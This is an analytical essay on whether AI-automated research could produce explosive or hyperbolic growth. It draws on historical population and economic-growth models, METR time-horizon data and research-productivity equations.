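Solomonoff's original calculation had no floor, but he did not believe in the infinity either. When Solomonoff (1985) described it in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed the rate of improvement would be proportional to the total number of human and artificial computer scientists. He counted time from the point when machines equal to the whole human computer-science community cost $100 million. With spending of $100 million a year, his equations reach infinity in under 5 years, compared with about 11 years at $10 million a year and about 21 at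 $1 million. A hundredfold cut in spending therefore delays the infinity by less than two decades.

He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down before that point. He thought the most critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, since this had always depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He still thought a scientific community at least 100 times as large was very likely within the 11 years.

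Ord thinks the generation time is very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some rounds of AI improvement can already take just seconds, as when an AI system redesigns its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Improving pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips would take decades. Short rounds can't replace the long ones, because a system that keeps rewriting its scaffold without changing the model will soon run out of useful changes. AI could shorten each kind of round a great deal, but building and testing things takes some time however clever the builder is. This is the best reason to think that no real intelligence explosion will follow a hyperbola all the way to infinity.

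### Does friction always prevent it?

Benford raised a different obstacle in Hanson's symposium, remarking that a simple resistive term prevents infinite growth. He thought such terms always exist, and had in mind glitches, power failures and the hostility of people the singularity leaves behind.

In an equation, a resistive term is something that we subtract from the speed of growth. The logistic equation is the standard case, and we can also write it as:

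dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The second term cancels a share A/K of the exponential growth, so A levels off at K. Subtracting a suitable term can limit faster growth too. If we subtract A⁴/10,000 from a growth speed of A², the singularity disappears and A levels off at 100. But when A is 10, the subtracted term removes only 1 per cent of the growth, so anyone measuring progress at that stage would probably see a clean hyperbola.

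But Benford's claim is too strong, because resistance prevents a singularity only if it eventually catches up with growth. Suppose A grows at a rate of A², and upkeep reduces that rate by half of A, as repairs do when there are more machines to maintain. If A starts at 1, upkeep cancels half the growth at first, but only 5 per cent of it by the time A is 10. The singularity still happens, after about 1.39 units of time instead of 1.

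With upkeep of this kind, A explodes if it starts at 0.6 but shrinks towards zero if it starts at 0.4, because upkeep then exceeds growth. In such a world, a war or disaster that pushed A below 0.5 would turn an explosion into a decline, and A would not recover without outside help.

Sandberg describes a model of city growth with the same structure. Larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, while the cost of maintaining their infrastructure is proportional to its size. The equation has a singularity if resources are plentiful enough, but the researchers who proposed the model did not expect cities to reach one. They thought growth would run into a shortage of resources and then reverse, unless an innovation lifted the limit and started a new cycle. Even very fast growth would therefore come in fits and starts, with each cycle shorter than the last. Innovations would have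 to come faster and faster, and the city would collapse if one came too late.

### Infinity on one scale, 100 per cent on another

All of this depends on what A measures. Suppose A is the average number of tasks that an AI system completes before it makes a mistake. A system that is 90 per cent reliable fails about once in 10 tasks, one that is 99 per cent reliable about once in 100, and one that is 99.9 per cent reliable about once in 1,000. If the system becomes perfectly reliable, it never fails, so A runs away to infinity even though reliability has only risen from 99.9 per cent to 100 per cent.

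Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole, in 1916, had an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary past which nothing can return. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from their choice of coordinates. The description also had an infinity at the centre of the black hole, which remained whatever coordinates they used.

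Whether growth is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which is used to rank players. But Elo is logarithmic, so it is equally correct to describe the same progress as an exponential rise in the odds that a program beats an opponent of fixed strength.

Switching to a logarithmic scale cannot hide a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. Scales with a maximum, such as percentages, can hide one, and so can scales that cover only some abilities. Ord gives the example that even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might produce a system that was mediocre at tasks where no automatic check can tell good answers from bad ones. One ability would then have gone to infinity while others plateaued.

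### What this means for METR's time horizons

Many people judge the speed of AI progress by the 50 per cent time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an AI agent completes successfully half the time, measured by how many hours a human expert would need. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The AI usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

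Like the time between failures, this number could go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. It would mean that no task of this kind was too long for the system. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) accepted a good argument that human-level AI would have an infinite time horizon, so growth in the horizon should eventually become faster than exponential. But an infinite horizon at the human level is little evidence of an ascent far beyond it. The horizon also measures the length of tasks, whereas Ord's theorem requires rounds of AI development to get shorter, and a longer horizon does not by itself shorten them.

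Time horizons vary between kinds of work as well. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evaluations with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), capability on automatically checkable tasks is still rising exponentially. Models do worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

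### What a short run of data leaves open

METR compared several curves against data on AI models released between 2019 and March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It saw no sign of a slowdown, and without one nobody can estimate the ceiling of a logistic curve.

Growth has since been faster. When METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, it put the doubling time over the whole record at 196 days. But it also reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026, or a doubling about every three and a half months. Hyperbolic growth would keep shortening the doubling time, but a single shift from a slow exponential to a faster one would also make recent doublings shorter.

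The measurements are too rough to separate these. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress will seem to speed up as AI crosses this range, even if its underlying ability improves steadily.

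Better measurements would help, but they could not settle whether the integral of 1/f(A) is finite. That depends on how f behaves as A grows without limit, which cannot be inferred with certainty from the levels AI has already passed. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. Many economic models would treat this as hyperbolic growth towards infinity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, A follows the curve e^(0.05t²), which rises more than a thousandfold in the first year but has no singularity.

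Progress does not need to keep accelerating to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. Governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, even if exact, would be only one point on the curve. We would learn more from knowing whether the speed-up grows as the models improve, and whether each new model takes less time to build than the last. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later training that rewards models for answers a computer can check. If those times stop falling while capability keeps rising, a hyperbola becomes much less likely, though growth could remain very fast for years.

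## Has technology ever grown smoothly?

In November 1960 *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from about the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them. The population on that curve became infinite in late 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026.

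Von Foerster and his students knew that most populations follow an S-curve, because crowding makes life harder. But humans communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow at a higher percentage rate. They assumed that the growth rate rises with some power of the population, and used the data to estimate the power. It came out very close to 1, which means that doubling the population doubles its growth rate. In Ord's equation this corresponds to an r of about 2. The resulting formula is

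N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula more or less divides 179 billion by the number of years left, so the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. It matched the historical estimates with a typical error of 7 per cent.

Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. That margin covers only the uncertainty in dating the infinity from the data, assuming the curve is right.

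| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For three decades the real population was higher than the formula's prediction. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published a paper in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population fell below the prediction in about 1993, according to the historian Alan MacEachern in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026).

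The growth rate had diverged from the curve much earlier. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that it peaked in the 1960s, just as the article appeared. By 1990 the formula required growth of 2.7 per cent a year, while the actual rate was below 2 per cent. The total population still looked right because it had started ahead of the forecast and takes decades to reflect a change in the growth rate. Anyone checking the forecast only against total population would have kept believing it for 25 years after the growth rate stopped rising.

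Growth slowed because people chose to have fewer children. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) describes how fertility in developed countries had fallen below replacement level by the 1980s, while birth rates in the developing world were falling ever faster. Von Foerster would not have been shocked. Rocha, who discussed the article with him, reports in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that he meant it partly as a joke about extrapolation and partly as a call to act. The article recommended cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and the rate is now slightly below that, mostly without the taxes and laws that people were proposing at the time. Population growth fell below the hyperbolic trend long before humanity ran out of food or space, and nothing in nearly 2,000 years of population figures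 suggested that it would.

### The case for long-run acceleration

Past acceleration may have been real even though one forecast failed. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer revived the idea with a better explanation. Suppose everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. A larger population then produces inventions faster. If better technology mainly allowed more people to survive before modern times, faster invention would also have made the population grow faster, so its growth rate would have risen in proportion to its size. Kremer found roughly that pattern in population estimates going back a million years.

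He also compared regions that had been isolated from one another, which required no curve fitting. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By 1500 Eurasia and Africa, the largest region, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with cities and farming, then Australia, then Tasmania, where people used simpler tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out. This ranking is what we would expect if more minds produce more technology, though five cases are not many, and the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

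The evidence from population figures has since weakened. TechSpot reports that adding United Nations data up to 2023 reduces the association between a large population and fast growth. Researchers also derive the early figures partly from assumptions about the technology people had at the time, so these figures are not fully independent evidence that technology and population rose together.

Hanson described the same history as a series of jumps. In a 2000 paper he divided the past two million years into three growth modes, hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady exponential rate. The economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years under hunting and every 900 years under farming. Under industry, in his best fit, it approaches a doubling every six years. Each new mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that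 another mode might begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days or weeks.

Hanson had also looked for acceleration within the industrial period, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998). He estimated that consumption per person was barely growing in 1750, but was growing by 0.8 per cent a year in 1825, 1.3 per cent in 1905 and 2 per cent in 1995. Over that period, annual population growth rose from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent. From these rates he inferred how much of the world's income people were investing, adjusted for the share of the benefit that investors keep. This measure rose from 13 to 68 per cent, and on the same trend it would approach 100 per cent around 2150, when very fast growth becomes possible in his model.

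That trend has since reversed. According to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, the world's population is growing by only 0.83 per cent a year. If we put that rate into Hanson's equations and leave growth in consumption per person at 2 per cent, his measure falls to about 57 per cent, most of the way back to where it was in 1905. His forecast depended on the same population boom as von Foerster's, though less obviously.

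The most careful attempt to fit a single curve is David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which uses gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE onward. In his model the growth rate rises with about the 0.55 power of output, so doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent. Random shocks, good and bad, also change the size of the economy and thus its later growth. Most historical figures fall close to the middle of the range that the model predicts from earlier ones. Projected forward, the model gives a median date of 2047 for output to become infinite. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that the model gives even odds of growth reaching 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate, by 2043.

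Roodman does not expect infinite output, just as von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. Roodman takes the tendency toward explosive growth as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable.

### One curve or a few jumps?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, tested the claim that from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, the economy's growth rate tended to rise in proportion to its size. He concluded that the evidence for it is poor.

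His main complaint was that the data were unreliable, because nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BCE or for most of the time since. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by as much as 15 per cent. Estimates still differ slightly today. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion people for July 2026, about 100 million fewer than the United Nations estimate. A gap of 1 per cent is too small to matter, but the errors in ancient figures are large enough to change the conclusion.

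If the world economy grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, growth at the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. That is far too much to believe, so growth must have sped up. But if the figure for the year 1 is too low and the economy only doubled by 1700, the same calculation gives about 60-fold growth, which is quite possible, so growth need not have sped up.

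Garfinkel fitted a curve to population figures from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and estimated that the growth rate varied with population size raised to a power between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean ordinary exponential growth. The clear acceleration came later, and Garfinkel thought a few separate changes might explain it just as well as one continuous process. Foragers who move around cannot accumulate much capital. Farmers can, but until they had coal and oil, the land available for crops, animals and wood limited their energy use. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, a one-off event, also contributed to the surge in population after 1500. Growth within each era could have been steady or erratic without giving any sign of what growth in the next would be like.

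Roodman replied that Garfinkel had focused too much on whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to size. A singularity follows if the growth rate rises with size raised to any power above zero, so ruling out a power of 1 does not rule out an explosion. He also objected to judging models by eye. Any curve fits any history if we can call the differences random error, so a fair comparison has to specify how the errors behave. For example, an S-curve that levels off in 1950 would be wrong in the same direction every year afterward, and a proper test would catch that. Nobody had specified a similarly explicit model for the jumps.

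But Roodman conceded that growth may well have accelerated in episodes. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a 10 per cent chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it actually was. The Industrial Revolution seems to have been more abrupt than smooth hyperbolic growth with ordinary random variation would predict.

He also noticed that jumps can lead to a singularity. If each of Hanson's modes lasts for a handful of doublings and each doubles a hundred times faster than the last, the durations of all future modes add up to a finite time, as in Solomonoff's example. Garfinkel's objections are therefore stronger against forecasting the date of an explosion than against the explosion itself. If growth is smooth, we can read the date from the curve, but if there were only two jumps in the past 10,000 years, they tell us very little about when to expect another or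 how large it will be. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* describes accelerating growth as a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the record, and the data don't seem to support more confidence than that.

### Bursts and reversals

Curves drawn through estimates centuries apart look smooth partly because they leave out what happened in between. The sociologist Jack Goldstone argued in 2002 that premodern history was full of what he called efflorescences, fairly sudden upturns in population, trade and output that often came with new institutions and cultural achievements. His examples include north-western Europe in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, the Dutch Republic in its golden age, and Qing China in the eighteenth century. People in these societies became more productive for generations, and then growth faded.

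Goldstone's account is that premodern economies often grew but rarely for long, which challenges the idea that they were stagnant and only modern ones grow. A historian in the Netherlands in 1650 would have had good reason to believe that steady progress had begun. Goldstone thought Britain's boom might have faded too if engineers had not learned to apply steam power and scientific methods to one industry after another.

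The economic historians Stephen Broadberry and John Wallis reached a similar conclusion from annual figures that go back to the thirteenth century. They separated the years in which income per person grew from those in which it shrank, and found that countries became rich mainly because income shrank less often and less severely. Growth in the good years usually became slower.

Suppose an economy grows by 4 per cent in half of all years and shrinks by 4 per cent in the other half. It makes no progress. If it instead grows by only 3 per cent in good years, but shrinks in just one year out of five and then by 2 per cent, its income rises by about 2 per cent a year on average and doubles every 35 years. The improvement comes from shrinking less often and by less, though someone who looked only at the long-run averages might think that people had become much faster at inventing things.

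Broadberry and Wallis credit the change mainly to better institutions, but also to less dependence on farming and changes in how often countries fought wars. If they are right, smooth modern growth depends on social arrangements that could fail, and fast technological progress would not necessarily preserve them. However, their figures measure output rather than technological capability. After a bad harvest, people are poorer but still know how to plough, so capability probably rose more steadily than income, except where war or collapse also destroyed knowledge.

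### How stalls add up to a smooth curve

Technology as a whole can grow smoothly even if every particular technology stalls. Suppose each technology in a series has a ceiling ten times as high as the last. Each one follows an S-curve, takes ten years to go from about 8 to 92 per cent of its ceiling, and begins its rise ten years after its predecessor. Their combined total then rises exactly tenfold every decade. It grows by a factor of 2.7 in one half of the decade and 3.7 in the other, but still looks almost straight on a logarithmic chart.

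If one of the successors, and everything after it, is ten years late, the total grows by only about 13 per cent in a five-year period when it should have grown 3.7-fold. Growth stays smooth only if the next technology is ready in time, and the curve of past growth contains no information about whether it will be.

Moore's law is the best-known case of smooth growth. Computing power per dollar kept rising through the changes from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and through a later change in how integrated circuits were improved. Until the early 2000s, engineers could make transistors smaller and run them faster without using more power per unit of chip area. When that stopped working, clock speeds, which had risen steeply for decades, almost levelled off. Manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto each chip and used them to build several processors side by side. Progress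 stalled for programmers who needed one long calculation to run faster, but people who could divide their work into many parts, as AI researchers can, hardly noticed.

The timing was partly planned. Chip companies and their suppliers published shared roadmaps, so each firm knew what the others would need and when. They also employed more and more researchers to keep to the schedule. A trend that people work this hard to maintain is likely to be smoother than one they only observe, but it can end when they decide it is no longer worth the money.

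In Hanson's symposium, Chislenko suggested that people who see a singularity coming tend to pick whichever quantity is about to peak. They have many quantities to choose from, and the one rising fastest attracts their attention. A quantity on an S-curve rises fastest at its inflection point. Henry Adams chose coal and von Foerster chose population, and neither quantity followed the curve he projected. In 1998 Hanson noted that population had been doubling roughly every 70 years, consumption per person every 35, scientific progress every 15, and computing power every 2. Someone who expects the whole economy to follow the fastest of these will expect a singularity much sooner than someone who picks the slowest.

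Chislenko's criticism is a reason for caution about METR's time horizons, which became famous because they were rising so quickly. That does not mean they are about to level off. Computing power was already the obvious thing to extrapolate when he wrote, and it rose enormously afterward. His criticism also applies less to broad measures such as world output, because economists did not choose them for how fast they grew.

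It is hard to predict when S-curves will bend, even for people who believe in them. The physicist Theodore Modis has spent his career fitting such curves. In a 2002 paper he took thirteen lists of the most important turning points since the Big Bang, and assumed that the shorter the gap between turning points, the faster complexity was rising. He preferred a logistic curve to an exponential, and concluded that the pace of change had already peaked. He predicted that the next turning point of comparable importance would come in the 2030s, and that later ones would be further and further apart.

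An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 would be hard to reconcile with Modis's curve, in which change has been slowing since about the turn of the century. One early milestone would not refute the curve, since someone still has to decide what counts as a milestone, but relying on that judgment is also a weakness of his method. People remember recent events in more detail, so the events on any list of great events will cluster near the present. Kurzweil's charts of accelerating evolution have the same defect. Modis also inferred that the universe is roughly halfway through its life, which seems too broad a conclusion to draw from a list of human inventions and a few biological ones.

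His forecasts about narrower subjects have failed too. His 2005 article *The End of the Internet Rush* concluded from S-curves that the boom in internet use was nearly over. About a billion people were online then, and about six billion are now. The biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed made the same mistake in 1920, when they fitted a logistic curve to the American census and calculated that the population would never exceed about 197 million. It passed that level in the 1960s, and JIRCAS's *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026) puts it at 350 million today.

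Pearl wrongly assumed that the conditions slowing growth would last, and von Foerster wrongly assumed the same about the conditions speeding it up. S-curves work best for something with a fixed and known limit, such as the share of households with a refrigerator, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. They work badly when people can raise the limit, as the makers of cheap smartphones did for the internet.

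### What steady American growth shows

The best evidence for smooth progress is income per person in the United States, which has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and rises almost twentyfold in 150. Electricity, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet all spread during that time, and none of them raised the growth rate for long. This counts against the view that a powerful new technology will set off explosive growth.

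This growth record is equally hard to reconcile with a prediction of stalls. Output fell by more than a quarter in the Great Depression, the largest setback in the series, but was back near its old trend within about a decade. Two world wars and the oil shocks of the 1970s did not permanently change the trend either. Growth has continued since the financial crisis of 2008, though at less than 2 per cent.

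But we can infer only so much from one country. Economists study the United States because it has been at or near the technological frontier throughout, which is Chislenko's selection effect again. Argentina was among the richer countries in 1900 and has since gone through many booms and collapses. A history that follows only the most successful country will make growth look smoother than it usually is. The world's leading economy could also grow steadily even if technology advances unevenly, because it is large and diverse enough for a surge in one industry to offset a slump in another.

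The leading explanation for steady growth of 2 per cent a year does not predict that it will last. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the same theory accounts for both 10,000 years of acceleration and 150 years of steady growth at the frontier. On this theory, for most of history more output led to more people, who had more ideas. That feedback ended when richer families began to have fewer children. The population and the number of researchers kept growing, but their growth no longer sped up as output rose. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that if ideas get harder to find, sustaining exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population.

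AI could restore the link between economic output and the number of researchers, because a richer economy can build more machines that do research, even if richer people have fewer children. A century and a half without explosive growth is therefore weak evidence about what would happen in such an economy. Without such machines, the same models predict that growth in income per person would eventually drift down towards zero as the population stops growing. The United Nations expects the world's population to be shrinking by 2084, and the Census Bureau expects it to peak in 2092. Moving a larger share of people into research would only delay the slowdown, because that share cannot exceed 100 per cent.

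## Would minds that improve themselves escape diminishing returns?

Machines that do research would end science's dependence on a growing human population, but they would not make the remaining discoveries any easier. Economists usually describe the two effects with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, for example the efficiency of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the amount of research effort, which for most of history has meant the number of researchers. δ sets the overall pace.

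The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 41 per cent faster, because some of them duplicate one another's work. β measures the fishing-out effect, which is how much harder new ideas get to find as people use up the easy ones. A team of constant size produces the same percentage growth forever if β is 0, but if β is 1 it makes the same absolute gain every year, so percentage growth falls.

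When researchers are human, their number must keep growing to sustain steady technological growth. If it grows by n per cent a year, technology ends up growing by λn/β per cent a year. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 3, a research workforce that grows by 3 per cent a year sustains technological growth of 1 per cent a year.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and A is the efficiency of its software. When A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. L is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

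dA/dt = δA^(1+λ−β)

This is Ord's equation with an r of 1 + λ − β, so growth explodes if λ is greater than β. In that case each improvement adds more than enough researchers to offset the ideas it uses up. In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
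| 1.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years |

In the top row, A becomes infinite after about 3.4 years. In the bottom row, A never stops rising, but its tenth doubling takes 23 years. Progress can therefore become very slow even after AI takes over research completely, and without coming near any physical limit.

### How quickly do ideas get harder to find?

The best-known estimates come from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. They compared growth in several industries with the research effort behind it. To keep Moore's law going, the semiconductor industry needed 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. They also found that research productivity across the American economy had halved about every 13 years since the 1930s.

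An explosion is still possible despite the eighteen-fold fall, because the industry got a lot for its extra effort. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. For growth to stay steady while effort rose 18-fold and technology rose 3-million-fold, λ has to be about five times β. If chips could do all the research needed to improve chips, and the pattern continued, their progress would explode. For the economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors put β at about 3 if λ is 1, so the ratio of λ to β is only a third, and growth would slow toward zero.

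An explosion is possible even if research productivity falls, as long as it doesn't fall too far with each doubling of the technology. AI software seems to be near the dividing line. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates in which the efficiency of AI algorithms and the research effort spent on them both triple every year, so efficiency doubles once for each doubling of effort, a ratio of 1. It also lists an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year, which would make the ratio about 2.

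These are averages over the past. The easy ideas might run out suddenly, and we couldn't predict that from a ratio measured while they were plentiful.

### One jump or many?

In 1998 Hanson argued that faster or smarter thinking would reduce the cost of some kinds of production once, so output would jump once and then grow no faster than before. IQ scores had risen a great deal over the twentieth century, but steadily. Decades of computer tools had made engineers more capable without speeding up Moore's law.

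We can put his argument into the research equation by doubling δ once and leaving the research to humans. Growth doubles at first, then falls back to its old rate as the researchers use up ideas sooner. Technology ends up ahead of its old path by a factor of 2^(1/β). That is a gain of 26 per cent with the β of 3 for the whole economy, and a 32-fold gain with a β of 0.2, which is about what the chip figures imply if λ is 1.

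Hanson's argument holds for a tool that improves once. It doesn't cover AI that does the research, because each gain then adds research effort that produces the next gain. Whether successive gains grow or die out depends, again, on λ and β.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that self-improvement would die out. He thinks the easy ideas in a field get used up whether the researchers are humans or machines. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. Regulators also demanded more evidence from drug companies over those decades, so a shortage of easy ideas is probably part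 of the reason for the fall in drug approvals, but not all of it.

Thorstad also criticises Chalmers for supporting the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over other people supposedly led to the computer. That is a single case from the beginning of computing, when more easy discoveries remained than at any time since, and fields often speed up early and slow down later.

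Another part of Thorstad's evidence is weaker. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. But as Ord points out, chess ratings are logarithmic, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in a program's odds of winning.

We can find out whether AI research will lead to runaway progress without deciding which capability scale is right. Cunningham and colleagues multiply how much a more efficient algorithm raises measured capability by how much a gain in measured capability raises research effort. Stretching the scale raises the first number and lowers the second by the same factor, so the product stays the same. A better chess program is no better at writing chess programs, so chess ratings have no bearing on this question anyway.

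Thorstad counts an advance as a singularity only if accelerating growth continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He concedes that diminishing returns may not be a serious obstacle to a shorter advance. If AI quickly surpassed the best human researchers and then ran out of easy ideas, he would be right about the singularity hypothesis, but the world would still have changed a lot.

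### When technologies improve one another

At an AI company, better software helps engineers design chips, better chips run more AI researchers, and both bring in money that pays for more of each. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modelled research as a network in which progress in each sector raises the productivity of research in others. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback from technology and money is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

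Two technologies can accelerate together even if each would slow down on its own. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.7 per cent and chip progress by 0.4 per cent, and that a 1 per cent improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.7 per cent and software progress by 0.4 per cent. Growth accelerates only if a 1 per cent improvement speeds up progress by more than 1 per cent, so either technology alone would slow down. But if both improve by 1 per cent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, which is enough for growth to accelerate. With more technologies, economists put all these effects into a matrix and check whether its dominant eigenvalue, which measures their combined strength, is above 1.

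Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. When AI takes over all software research and just 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a mathematical singularity within six years.

That result depends on several assumptions. AI has to be able to do all of software research, including the parts it now does badly. The returns to research have to stay about as high as the trends imply while capability rises by many orders of magnitude. Output has to fund more research, and in Cunningham and colleagues' version of the model, chips and data accumulate in proportion to output. Davidson and colleagues find that the result holds despite bottlenecks only if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. Even if all these assumptions hold, Ord's theorem implies that progress would be very fast rather than infinite if each round of AI development had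 a minimum length.

Even people who find this kind of model convincing think progress might not keep accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50 per cent chance that the software loop alone is enough to keep progress accelerating. The figure is about 65 per cent for the loop that improves chip technology and 80 per cent for the one that produces more chips. The two loops more likely to work need factories, so progress could slow after a burst in software and pick up again once the hardware arrives.

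Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate a 60 per cent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one. They are uncertain partly because they don't know how close software already is to its maximum efficiency. If it is close, the explosion would end early.

### How near is the threshold?

The simple equation assumes that doubling the efficiency of AI software doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues tried to replace that assumption with data. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two Anthropic models released in 2026. Assuming the ratio of 1 above, a 15 per cent increase in research effort for each extra point would be enough for AI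 progress to sustain its own acceleration without growth in computing power or staff.

Their best guess at the actual figure is about 9 per cent a point, though they think the productivity estimate behind it is probably too high. Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. If it only made them twice as productive, the figure is about 4 per cent.

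The conclusion could also be wrong in the other direction. If algorithms become ten times as efficient every year, rather than three times, the same formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is below the estimate of 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect of each point is rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is useful mainly because it identifies which numbers AI companies would have to publish to settle the matter.

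Their appendix describes a further problem, which is that some algorithmic improvements work well only in very large models. In an extreme case, a new algorithm doesn't help until the company has enough computing power to exploit it. In that case, if the supply of chips stopped growing, capability would level off no matter how many good algorithms the AI researchers invented.

### Can a million researchers work at once?

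If AI takes over research, L may grow far beyond anything in the historical data from which economists estimate λ. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that the standard equation fails at that point, because it implies that enough researchers could make progress as fast as we like. But no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

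Trammell therefore adds another quantity, the technology for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. At any moment, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them all at once. If a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only ten thousand, adding another million achieves nothing until its coordination methods improve. What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast those methods improve.

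| How fast methods of parallel research improve | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | An explosion, as in the standard models |
| Faster than technology in general, but slower than research effort | A slower explosion |
| Only fast enough to support exponential growth | Faster growth that does not keep accelerating |

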